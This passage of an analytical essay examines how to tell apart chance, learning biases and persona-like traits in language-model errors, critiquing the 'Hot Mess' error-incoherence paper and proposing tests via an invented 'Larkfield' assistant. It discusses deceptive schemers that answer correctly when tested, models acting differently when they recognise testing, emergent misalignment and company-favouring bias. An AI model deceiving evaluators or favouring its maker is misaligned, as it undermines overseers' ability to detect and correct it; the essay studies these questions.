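If a model's most common answer is right, all its wrong answers count in the numerator as well as the denominator. On a three-option question, a model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

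Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. On five of them, it is right eight times and wrong twice. On the other five, it is always wrong, giving the same answer eight times and a different one twice. It departs from its most common answers 20 times and is wrong 60 times, so its error-incoherence, the first number divided by the second, is 0.33. A larger model is right nine times and wrong once on each of nine questions, and on the tenth it gives one wrong answer nine times and another once. It has 10 departures and 19 wrong answers, so its error-incoherence is 0.53, higher than the small model's even though it changes its answer half as often.

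Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original data with four other measures of consistency, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, the largest model in each of the three families was more consistent than the smallest by all four measures. The original result still correctly describes the makeup of the errors, but it doesn't show that larger models become more erratic.

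This criticism applies less to the result about reasoning length. Accuracy falls on questions that need longer reasoning, which by itself should lower error-incoherence, yet error-incoherence rises. On SWE-bench the link with accuracy is even more direct. If the model's code passes a test in a fraction p of runs, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence for that test equals its pass rate, p. Hägele and colleagues still found higher error-incoherence in longer runs, which were about as accurate as shorter ones.

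Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the trend on easy questions, because they account for more of a model's apparent errors as the model improves. Hägele and colleagues assume the key has no mistakes, but if a model always gives the true answer to a question whose key is wrong, its error on that question is counted entirely as bias.

Models do make some errors consistently, though. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen and Llama models science and trivia questions and counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeated it. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. This agrees with the trend on easy questions. The researchers suggest that misconceptions in the training data may be a cause, but most of the errors were specific to one model.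 A 70-billion-parameter Llama model made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made a self-consistent one.

### A network trained to imitate an optimizer

Multiple-choice tests give a model no goal to pursue step by step, so Hägele and colleagues also built a task that has one. They used an optimizer, a procedure that moves toward the lowest value of a function. It worked on a bowl-shaped function of four variables and always took steps of length 0.005 in the steepest downward direction. They recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each next step, written out as digits. Each network then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points.

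Larger networks ended closer to the minimum, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

That may read too much into the result. Every network had the same target, and the small ones missed it because they couldn't follow the path. RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that bias from a lack of ability isn't the same as bias from a tendency to do something else. The variance here is also of a different kind. The networks always chose their most probable token, so the variance measures differences between starting points, not between repeated attempts.

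The optimizer may account for part of the trend. Because its steps have a fixed length, it can't settle exactly at the minimum and should end up slightly to one side or another, depending on where it started. Even a perfect copy of the optimizer would therefore have some error left, nearly all of it variance.

### Does bias amount to a goal?

A model doesn't need an objective for its errors to be dominated by bias, although Hägele and colleagues describe such errors as "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective". For example, a model that always gives the familiar answer to an altered riddle also scores as pure bias.

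In an economics example from *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026), four models predicted the effects of 40 real policies, making ten attempts for each combination of model, policy and prompt. In one well-known case, more parents came late to collect their children after a daycare center began fining them for it. The models predicted this correctly only 39% of the time. On questions that asked for the direction of a surprising effect like this one, taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy only from 69% to 71.9%.

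The errors were therefore mostly consistent, but it would be odd to say that the models had a goal about daycare fines. The paper attributes the errors to a pull toward intuitive answers. That may be right for this case, but accuracy on the unsurprising policies was no better (68.2%), so intuition can't explain all the errors.

Error-incoherence can at best distinguish random error from the other two explanations. It can't distinguish a learning bias from a persona, because both can make a model repeat the same mistake. A persona can also look like random error, because it may appear only some of the time. If a model gives harmful answers to a question on 20% of attempts and we score each answer only as harmful or harmless, its error-incoherence is nearly 1. By this measure, the models with emergent misalignment would mostly look like a hot mess, even though their harmful answers have a recognizable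 character.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias further:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec.

The first term is the average difference between the model's behaviour and its training objective. The second is the difference between that objective and what the developers intended. "Mesa" comes from "mesa-optimizer", a term for a trained system that itself pursues an objective, but the first term includes any average difference, whether or not the system pursues an objective.

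They didn't measure the two terms separately, and they believe misspecified objectives played no meaningful part in their tasks. When an objective is badly specified, they expect bias_spec to dominate as models improve, because better training reduces the other errors but not bias_spec. For example, a model trained perfectly on tests that give no credit for "I don't know" would always guess.

Errors from learning biases can count as either bias_mesa or bias_spec, depending on the objective. If the objective is to decode correctly, GPT-4's decoding of "owl" as "own" is part of bias_mesa because it departs from that objective. If the objective is to predict ordinary text, the error is part of bias_spec, because "own" was usually a good prediction and the error comes from using a text predictor to read ciphers. Neither interpretation requires GPT-4 to have a goal of its own.

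### The dispute over "incoherence"

RobertM mainly objects that the paper gave "incoherence" a technical meaning and then drew conclusions that depend on the everyday one. Under the technical definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is highly coherent, while a model whose errors are tiny but almost entirely due to variance is highly incoherent. The second model could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively.

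In replies under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, Hägele and colleagues accepted that the word "incoherence" had confused readers and apologized for a hasty blog post. They later changed the term to "error-incoherence". In the revised paper, they call the effect of reasoning length their most robust finding and describe the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent.

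They still defended the paper's main argument. If a model's errors are mostly variance, they replied, any goal it wasn't trained to pursue is unlikely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time. They also rejected the charge that the paper leaves out deceptive schemers, meaning systems that hide a goal of their own. A schemer would consistently produce the wrong outcome, they said, so its errors would count as bias.

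That holds only if the schemer acts on its goal in the test. A schemer that answers benchmark questions correctly shows no error, and one that acts on its goal in only a few of 30 attempts shows mostly variance.

Variance may not be a sign of disorder either. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Graham and colleagues add that a perfectly coherent model can vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. Hägele and colleagues' most striking example, in which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected, could have either cause.

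To rule out these causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model grouped the replies into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code averaged about 2.4, and when asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 replies. Some of this may be general damage from the fine-tuning, since the model's score on a test of school mathematics also fell from 94% to 78%.

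## How to tell a learning bias from chance and from character

Asking a model the same question many times shows which of its errors are consistent. Both a learning bias and a character can make errors consistent, so telling them apart takes other tests. The table compares the nine cases on the points that matter for those tests.

| Case | Direction of the error | What predicts it | Same in new samples and new training runs? | Shrinks with data or size? | Carries over to unrelated subjects? |
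|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial language | Too little probability on rare sentences, too much on garbled ones | A sentence's true probability; the damage to a string | Samples: yes. Runs: same direction in two architectures | With data, then levels off; little with size | No separate subjects |
| Pythia and its corpus | Flatter than the counts; pulled toward common words | Number of continuations; word frequency | Samples: yes. Runs: mostly | Generally yes | Follows word statistics, not subject |
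| Output layer | Probability leaks to related words | Positions of word vectors; width | Samples: yes. Runs: expected, untested | Partly, with width | Only where words form the same pattern |
| Simple patterns first | Toward simple rules and short phrases | Sensitivity; frequency | Samples: yes. Runs: similar order | Usually, but not for long parity | Follows complexity, not subject |
| Rare facts | Plausible falsehoods, sometimes common answers | Mentions in the training text | Samples: the error often stays but the answer varies. Runs: untested | Yes | To rare facts of any kind, not famous ones |
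| Ciphers and riddles | Toward familiar text | The answer's probability as text; recall of the original | Samples: yes. Runs: untested | Less in reasoning models | To other tasks with a familiar wrong answer |
| Survey answers | Toward option A or larger groups; after post-training, toward liberal views | Letter frequency; for the rest, only partial predictors | Samples: yes. Runs: untested | Letter bias shrinks with size | The political lean partly does |
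| Emergent misalignment | Harmful or hostile answers | The character that the examples imply; similarity to them | Samples: in some answers only. Runs: yes | Shrinks with harmless examples, but can return | Yes |
| Reasoning models | No common direction | Reasoning length predicts only inconsistency | Samples: partly. Runs: untested | Inconsistent errors do; consistent ones hardly | Untested |

Several learning biases also cause errors across subjects, so distinguishing them from character depends on where the errors stop. Errors about rare facts stop at famous people, and anyone could find that limit by counting how often each person is mentioned in the training data. A count like that would not explain why a model trained to write insecure code also praises Nazis.

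The evidence is thinnest on new training runs.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a company called Larkfield sells an AI assistant and has two rivals, Morrow and Tessel. Larkfield has 20% of the market, but its assistant estimates its share at 30%.

The excess could be chance. It could also be a learning bias, if the training text mentions Larkfield more often than its sales warrant. Or the assistant could be simulating a loyal employee who talks up the company. The three explanations predict different results on most of the tests.

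| Test | Chance | Learning bias | Loyal character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask 100 times | The average falls to 20%, unless the accident happened in training | The average stays near 30% | The average stays near 30% |
| Retrain with new seeds | The excess changes or disappears | The excess remains | The excess remains |
| Predict errors from mentions | No relation | Every company's error follows its mentions | Larkfield gains and its rivals lose |
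| Balance the mentions in the training text | No consistent effect | The excess disappears | The excess remains |
| Ask about other subjects | No pattern | Errors follow the text on each subject | Larkfield comes off well throughout |
| Make a high share costly for Larkfield | No consistent effect | No change | The figure falls, if the character pursues Larkfield's interests |
| Suppress a "loyalty" direction in the network | No consistent effect | No change | The excess shrinks |

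### Asking again and training again

If the assistant's answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of 100 answers will usually be within 2 points of its long-run value. An average of 30% would then rule out sampling as the cause.

Retraining a model tests whether an error was an accident of a single training run. A few runs prove little if we look only at the direction of the error. If each run were equally likely to err upward or downward, three runs would all err upward one time in eight. It would be much stronger evidence if all three erred upward by about 10 points. The runs also have to be independent from the start.

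Neither test separates a learning bias from a character.

### Predicting the error from something measured beforehand

Suppose researchers first study markets unrelated to AI, such as cars and shoes, and find that the assistant's estimates fall halfway between a company's true market share and its share of mentions in the training text. They can then count mentions of the three AI companies and write down a forecast of the assistant's estimates before asking it about them.

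| Company | True share | Share of mentions | Forecast from mentions | Forecast from loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 20% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Morrow | 40% | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| Tessel | 40% | 10% | 25% | 35% |

The loyalty forecast assumes that the assistant takes Larkfield's extra share equally from its rivals. Both explanations fit the figure for Larkfield, which is the error they were meant to explain. Their predictions differ for Morrow, whose share should be too high if mentions cause the error and too low if loyalty does.

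This test can mislead because the number of mentions may be correlated with other causes of the error. Larkfield might have had 30% of the market when people wrote most of the training text, in which case the assistant is out of date. Larkfield's name might also be common because the post-training examples mention it, usually with approval, so frequency and praise rise together. Few developers publish their training text, so outsiders often have to count mentions in public web pages instead.

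Another check is to test other companies' models. If Morrow's assistant also gives Larkfield 30%, loyalty to Larkfield is a poor explanation. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) made a similar comparison using public data from an earlier study, in which language models preferred text by language models when people did not. The models shared this preference, which could have been mistaken for a preference for their own text. The analysis allowed for how much all the models favored each model's text and how readily each model chose model-written text. The remaining preference for a model's own text was about 2 percentage points, and 17 of 120 reshufflings of the labels gave a preference at least that large.

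### Changing the architecture or the data

Researchers can also change the suspected cause and see whether the error changes. This worked when they replaced the output layer and when they balanced how often the training text mentioned each country.

An experiment that removed mentions of Larkfield from the training text until they matched the company's sales would also remove praise of Larkfield, which may be what taught the assistant to be loyal. The effects of frequency and praise could be separated by training four small models, one for each combination of frequent or rare mentions and flattering or neutral tone. If the excess appeared whenever mentions were frequent, whatever their tone, frequency would be the cause.

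If the excess followed the flattering tone instead, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned a loyal character or only a connection between Larkfield's name and large numbers. Each of the four versions would also need several seeds, and small models may not behave like the assistant that prompted the question.

### Looking for one trait across subjects

If an assistant has a trait, measuring that trait on some topics should predict the assistant's behaviour on others. The easiest measurement is a questionnaire. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve post-trained models standard questionnaires on self-control and the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models then did tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, two kinds of honesty, and sycophancy,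 the tendency to give in to a user's opinion.

Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, where chance would give 50%. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but hardly changed how often it gave in to the user.

These results are weaker evidence against traits than they seem, because broad traits predict specific behaviours poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.2. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked eleven models about the behaviour itself, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on three of four tasks,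 while the Big Five still predicted almost nothing.

On the remaining task, which measured implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59. Models whose output stated a firmer intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped answers.

If a model fills in a questionnaire and then does a task in the same conversation, it can read its earlier answers, so its behaviour can match them even without a trait. Kocielnik and colleagues also put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The link between answers and behaviour then largely disappeared for sycophancy but remained for implicit bias, where the models behaved almost the same from one conversation to the next. Any test for a trait should therefore use separate conversations.

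Researchers can also infer a hidden quantity from a model's behaviour without asking the model about it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could represent what a model believes about a case. They gave nine models 500 cases of each of three kinds: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify hidden enemies), and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict.

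Each model gave 16 answers per case, including a probability, several decisions and several bets. These answers should be consistent. A model that estimates a patient's chance of kidney disease at 25% should recommend screening if the threshold is 20%, but not if it is 33%. It should accept a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise, but refuse one that wins only 2 for the same possible loss.

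Smolin and Wilder inferred a number z between 0 and 1 for each case from some of the answers, then used it to predict the others. For a yes/no decision j, the prediction is

logit P(yes) = a_j + b_j · logit(z), with b_j > 0,

where logit(p) means log(p/(1 − p)), and a_j and b_j are constants for that decision. The condition on b_j means that a stronger belief can only make "yes" more likely. Without restrictions of this sort, a single number could in principle encode any pattern of answers, and a good fit would mean nothing.

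For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, a formula fitted in two of the fields also worked well in the third.

This is good evidence that one hidden quantity can underlie many kinds of answer, but the quantity is a belief about one patient or one player, not a trait. To test for loyalty the same way, researchers would need loyalty scores for many assistants or fine-tuned copies, because a single assistant has only one level of loyalty and a correlation needs several. They could infer each assistant's score from its reviews of Larkfield's products, then use the score to predict what it says about Larkfield's market share.

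Some models show something like loyalty to the companies that made them. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) used 25 prompts to have 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They compared how favorably each model treated its own company and the others, so a model that treated every company kindly would not count as loyal. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favored their own companies. Finke and Casper found no evidence that models from Alibaba, Meta or Google did.

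The largest effect, for xAI, was 0.15. A score of 1 would mean entirely favorable answers about a model's own company and entirely unfavorable ones about all others. Finke and Casper leave open whether developers caused the favoritism on purpose, by accident, or not at all.

The favoritism doesn't seem to extend to every subject. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models responded to a post tagged with a company's name by estimating the probability that language models would lead to human-level general AI by 2035. GPT-5.5, which was also in the news study, gave the same estimate when the tag was OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate about 3.9% lower when the tag was Google. But one forecast is a narrow test, and it's not obvious that a higher estimate would flatter the company.

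Even if a model favored Larkfield on every subject, that would not prove that a single trait caused the favoritism. If the training text praised Larkfield in product reviews, news and market reports, the model could have learned each kind of praise separately.

### Changing which action serves the goal

An assistant might praise Larkfield out of habit or because praise helps Larkfield. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to tell the difference by defining agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

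The main example is a mouse that chooses between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left, while one with a habit of turning right will keep going right.

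Psychologists use a similar test, called outcome devaluation, which *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) adapts to AI agents. The experimenter trains an action with a reward and then makes the reward worthless. The action stops if it was goal-directed and continues if it was a habit.

In the Larkfield case, researchers could tell the assistant that a regulator will fine each company in proportion to the assistant's estimate of its market share. An assistant that serves Larkfield's interests should then lower its estimate for Larkfield and raise its estimates for rivals, while one that only follows how often each company is mentioned should give the same answers as before.

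The test has two complications. First, companies under investigation usually argue that their share is small, so mentioning a regulator could lead any text predictor to give low figures. In that case, the figures for all three companies should fall when the researchers ask about each separately. Second, the assistant might just become more careful. If a loyal assistant switched to the true figures, it would lower Larkfield's share from 30% to 20% and raise both rivals' from 35% to 40%, which would look like strategy. Only an estimate clearly below 20% would be good evidence that the assistant is serving Larkfield.

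In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models repeatedly choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or saving the lives of people from different countries. A ranking fitted to a model's choices predicted about 94% of its other choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the text won.

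Judges who didn't know which outcome each text was for preferred the one written for the better-liked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. The models could write better, since texts written with an added instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time. So consistent preferences don't have to act as goals.

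In the same study, one kind of outcome did make the models write worse. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, they won only 40.5% of comparisons with a version that had no sponsor. They may have been holding back to prevent harm, or the harmful wording may have disrupted their writing.

Failure to reach a goal can also come from lack of ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a consistent failure may mean only that an agent is not capable enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities would allow:

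goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

They estimated these abilities from separate subtasks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as many times as it liked, but the measurements were inaccurate. Suppose random choices give 14 cm, full use of its measuring ability would give 18 cm, and the model reaches 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 14)/(18 − 14), or 0.75.

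Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on some tasks. They measured blocks less often when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, as a stable trait would produce. But the tasks covered only goals given in the prompt, not any goals the models might already have had.

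Researchers could apply the same correction to Larkfield by giving the assistant a table of sales and asking it to calculate each company's share. If it gets Morrow and Tessel right but still overstates Larkfield, a lack of information can't explain the error, and the number of mentions can't explain it in any simple way.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. They build a model of someone who pursues the goal with some degree of competence, choose the degree that fits best, and compare its predictions with random guessing. For a single choice among N actions,

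score = average log probability of the actual choice under that model − log(1/N).

A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19, while one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The score depends on which goals the researchers consider. Any fixed behaviour gets the maximum score for the goal of behaving in exactly that way, so MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would be of little use. For example, the claim that the assistant wants to say 30% predicts its answer perfectly but doesn't explain why it gives that answer.

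### Intervening on the persona

A simple way to change a model's persona is to tell it that it is a different model. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o rated job candidates who praised different AI products. When told that it was ChatGPT, it gave the candidate who praised GPT an average of 5.17 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When told that it was Gemini, it gave the GPT candidate 5.05 and the Gemini candidate 5.12. In 20 of 24 such tests on GPT-4o and a Gemini model, the ratings significantly favored the assigned identity.

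Mentions in the training text can't explain the reversal, because the training text stayed the same. But the experiment shows only that a prompt can create favoritism. Even if Larkfield's assistant started to favor Morrow when told that Morrow had built it, the original excess for Larkfield could still have come from mentions. To rule that out, the excess for Larkfield would also have to disappear.

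A more direct method is to change the network's internal activity, as researchers did with the "toxic persona" direction. For Larkfield, they could find a loyalty direction by comparing prompts that describe a loyal employee with prompts that describe a neutral analyst, using questions unrelated to market share. They could then subtract that direction while asking about market share. If loyalty causes the excess, the excess should shrink, while estimates for car makers should stay the same. Subtracting random directions of the same length should have no consistent effect.

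It is hard to know what the direction represents. It might represent praise in general, or confident sales talk, and removing either could lower the estimate even if the model has no loyalty. Han and colleagues also found that their persona prompts changed how models described themselves much more than how they behaved, so a direction found from such prompts might control only the self-descriptions.

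*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a related problem with looking for goals inside a network. A classifier that detects goals has to learn from examples that someone has already labeled as goal-directed, and researchers can only hope that it generalizes to other systems.

### Can an inductive bias explain any error?

Critics of the learning-bias explanation can object that it is unfalsifiable, because whatever a model gets wrong, someone can find a bias that would have produced the error. For example, someone defending the explanation could say that the training text mentioned Larkfield too often if the assistant overstates Larkfield's share, or that the text was out of date if the assistant understates it.

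The objection is correct about explanations that people choose after seeing the error. Suppose we know whether a model overstates or understates the shares of five companies, and we try 20 possible predictors, such as mentions, age and name length. If all 20 are independent and useless, each still has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five directions right. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (31/32)^20, or 47%, compared with 3% for a single useless predictor named in advance.

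The remedy is to state the prediction beforehand, including how to measure the predictor and what result would count against it. The forecast from mentions meets this standard because it gives figures for Morrow and Tessel before anyone asks about them. Some of the nine cases come close. McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training objective that ciphers with unlikely answers would be harder, and Chang and McCallum used geometry to specify which pairs of words would cause trouble and which would not. But nobody has tested the formula for partial pooling against counts of training text.

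Explanations based on character or chance also need to state what they predict. MacDermott and colleagues point out that for any behaviour, someone can invent a peculiar goal that the behaviour maximizes. A persona is just as flexible, since a loyal employee might exaggerate the company's share to impress customers or understate it to seem modest. Chance explains nothing unless researchers specify how much variation they expect. Registering a plan in advance, as Finke and Casper did, prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result, but it doesn't help them decide between explanations unless the plan states what each one predicts.

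### Is a persona more than a learned regularity?

A network learns its persona from data, and emergent misalignment suggests that a learning bias can even determine which persona it adopts. But explaining an error by character can still lead to different predictions than explaining it by a learning bias. If a model has learned that certain traits belong together, training it to show one of them should bring out the others, even when no example in that training shows them.

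*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tested this with two models and three invented profiles, one of which combined a love of owls with a love of acacia trees. The researchers trained each model on a profile, then, in a second stage, trained it to show only one of the profile's two behaviours. The other behaviour then appeared in all six combinations of model and profile, in 25 to 93% of answers. It never appeared after either stage alone.

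Frequency alone would not predict this result, because the second stage gave the models no examples of the behaviour that emerged. The result also doesn't require a person-like character, since a learned link between owls and acacias would be enough. Researchers can therefore learn more by asking how many behaviours are linked and whether a description of a character predicts the links. For example, if an assistant acted like a loyal employee of Larkfield, it would overstate the company's sales, play down its scandals and recommend its products. If training the assistant to stop one of these habits also weakened the other two, that would be good evidence of a common cause.

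### Where behaviour can't decide

If a learning bias and a character predict the same answers, more answers cannot change the odds between them. This is almost true of invented birthdays, which fit both missing information and a bluffing character. It is also almost true of answers to altered riddles, which fit both a learned expectation of tricks and a suspicious character.

If Larkfield's post-training examples praised the company on every subject that testers might try, a model with a loyal character would give the same answers as a model with a large set of separate habits. A model that pursued Larkfield's interests could also give accurate figures whenever it recognized that researchers were likely to be testing it.

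A goal can also be described at different levels of detail. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs to cheese wants that piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger. Similarly, an assistant that praises Larkfield might be serving the company or trying to please its users, who are Larkfield's customers. Asking the same question on behalf of a Morrow customer would separate those two goals, but one could always describe the goal more finely. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be too strong, since a description of the goal that lets us correctly predict how the assistant will respond to the regulator is more useful than one that doesn't, even if a finer description would lead to the same prediction.

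By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat together with its design process is an agent with a goal, while the thermostat alone is not. The thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do that. A network whose training has ended is usually not an agent on its own either, though a language model can still respond to changes that the prompt describes. If Larkfield kept whichever version of its assistant sold the most subscriptions, the assistant could come to overstate the company's share without pursuing any goal of its own. Its answers might not change in the regulator test, but the next version's answers might if Larkfield's incentives had changed. Detecting this would require the records of how Larkfield chose between versions.
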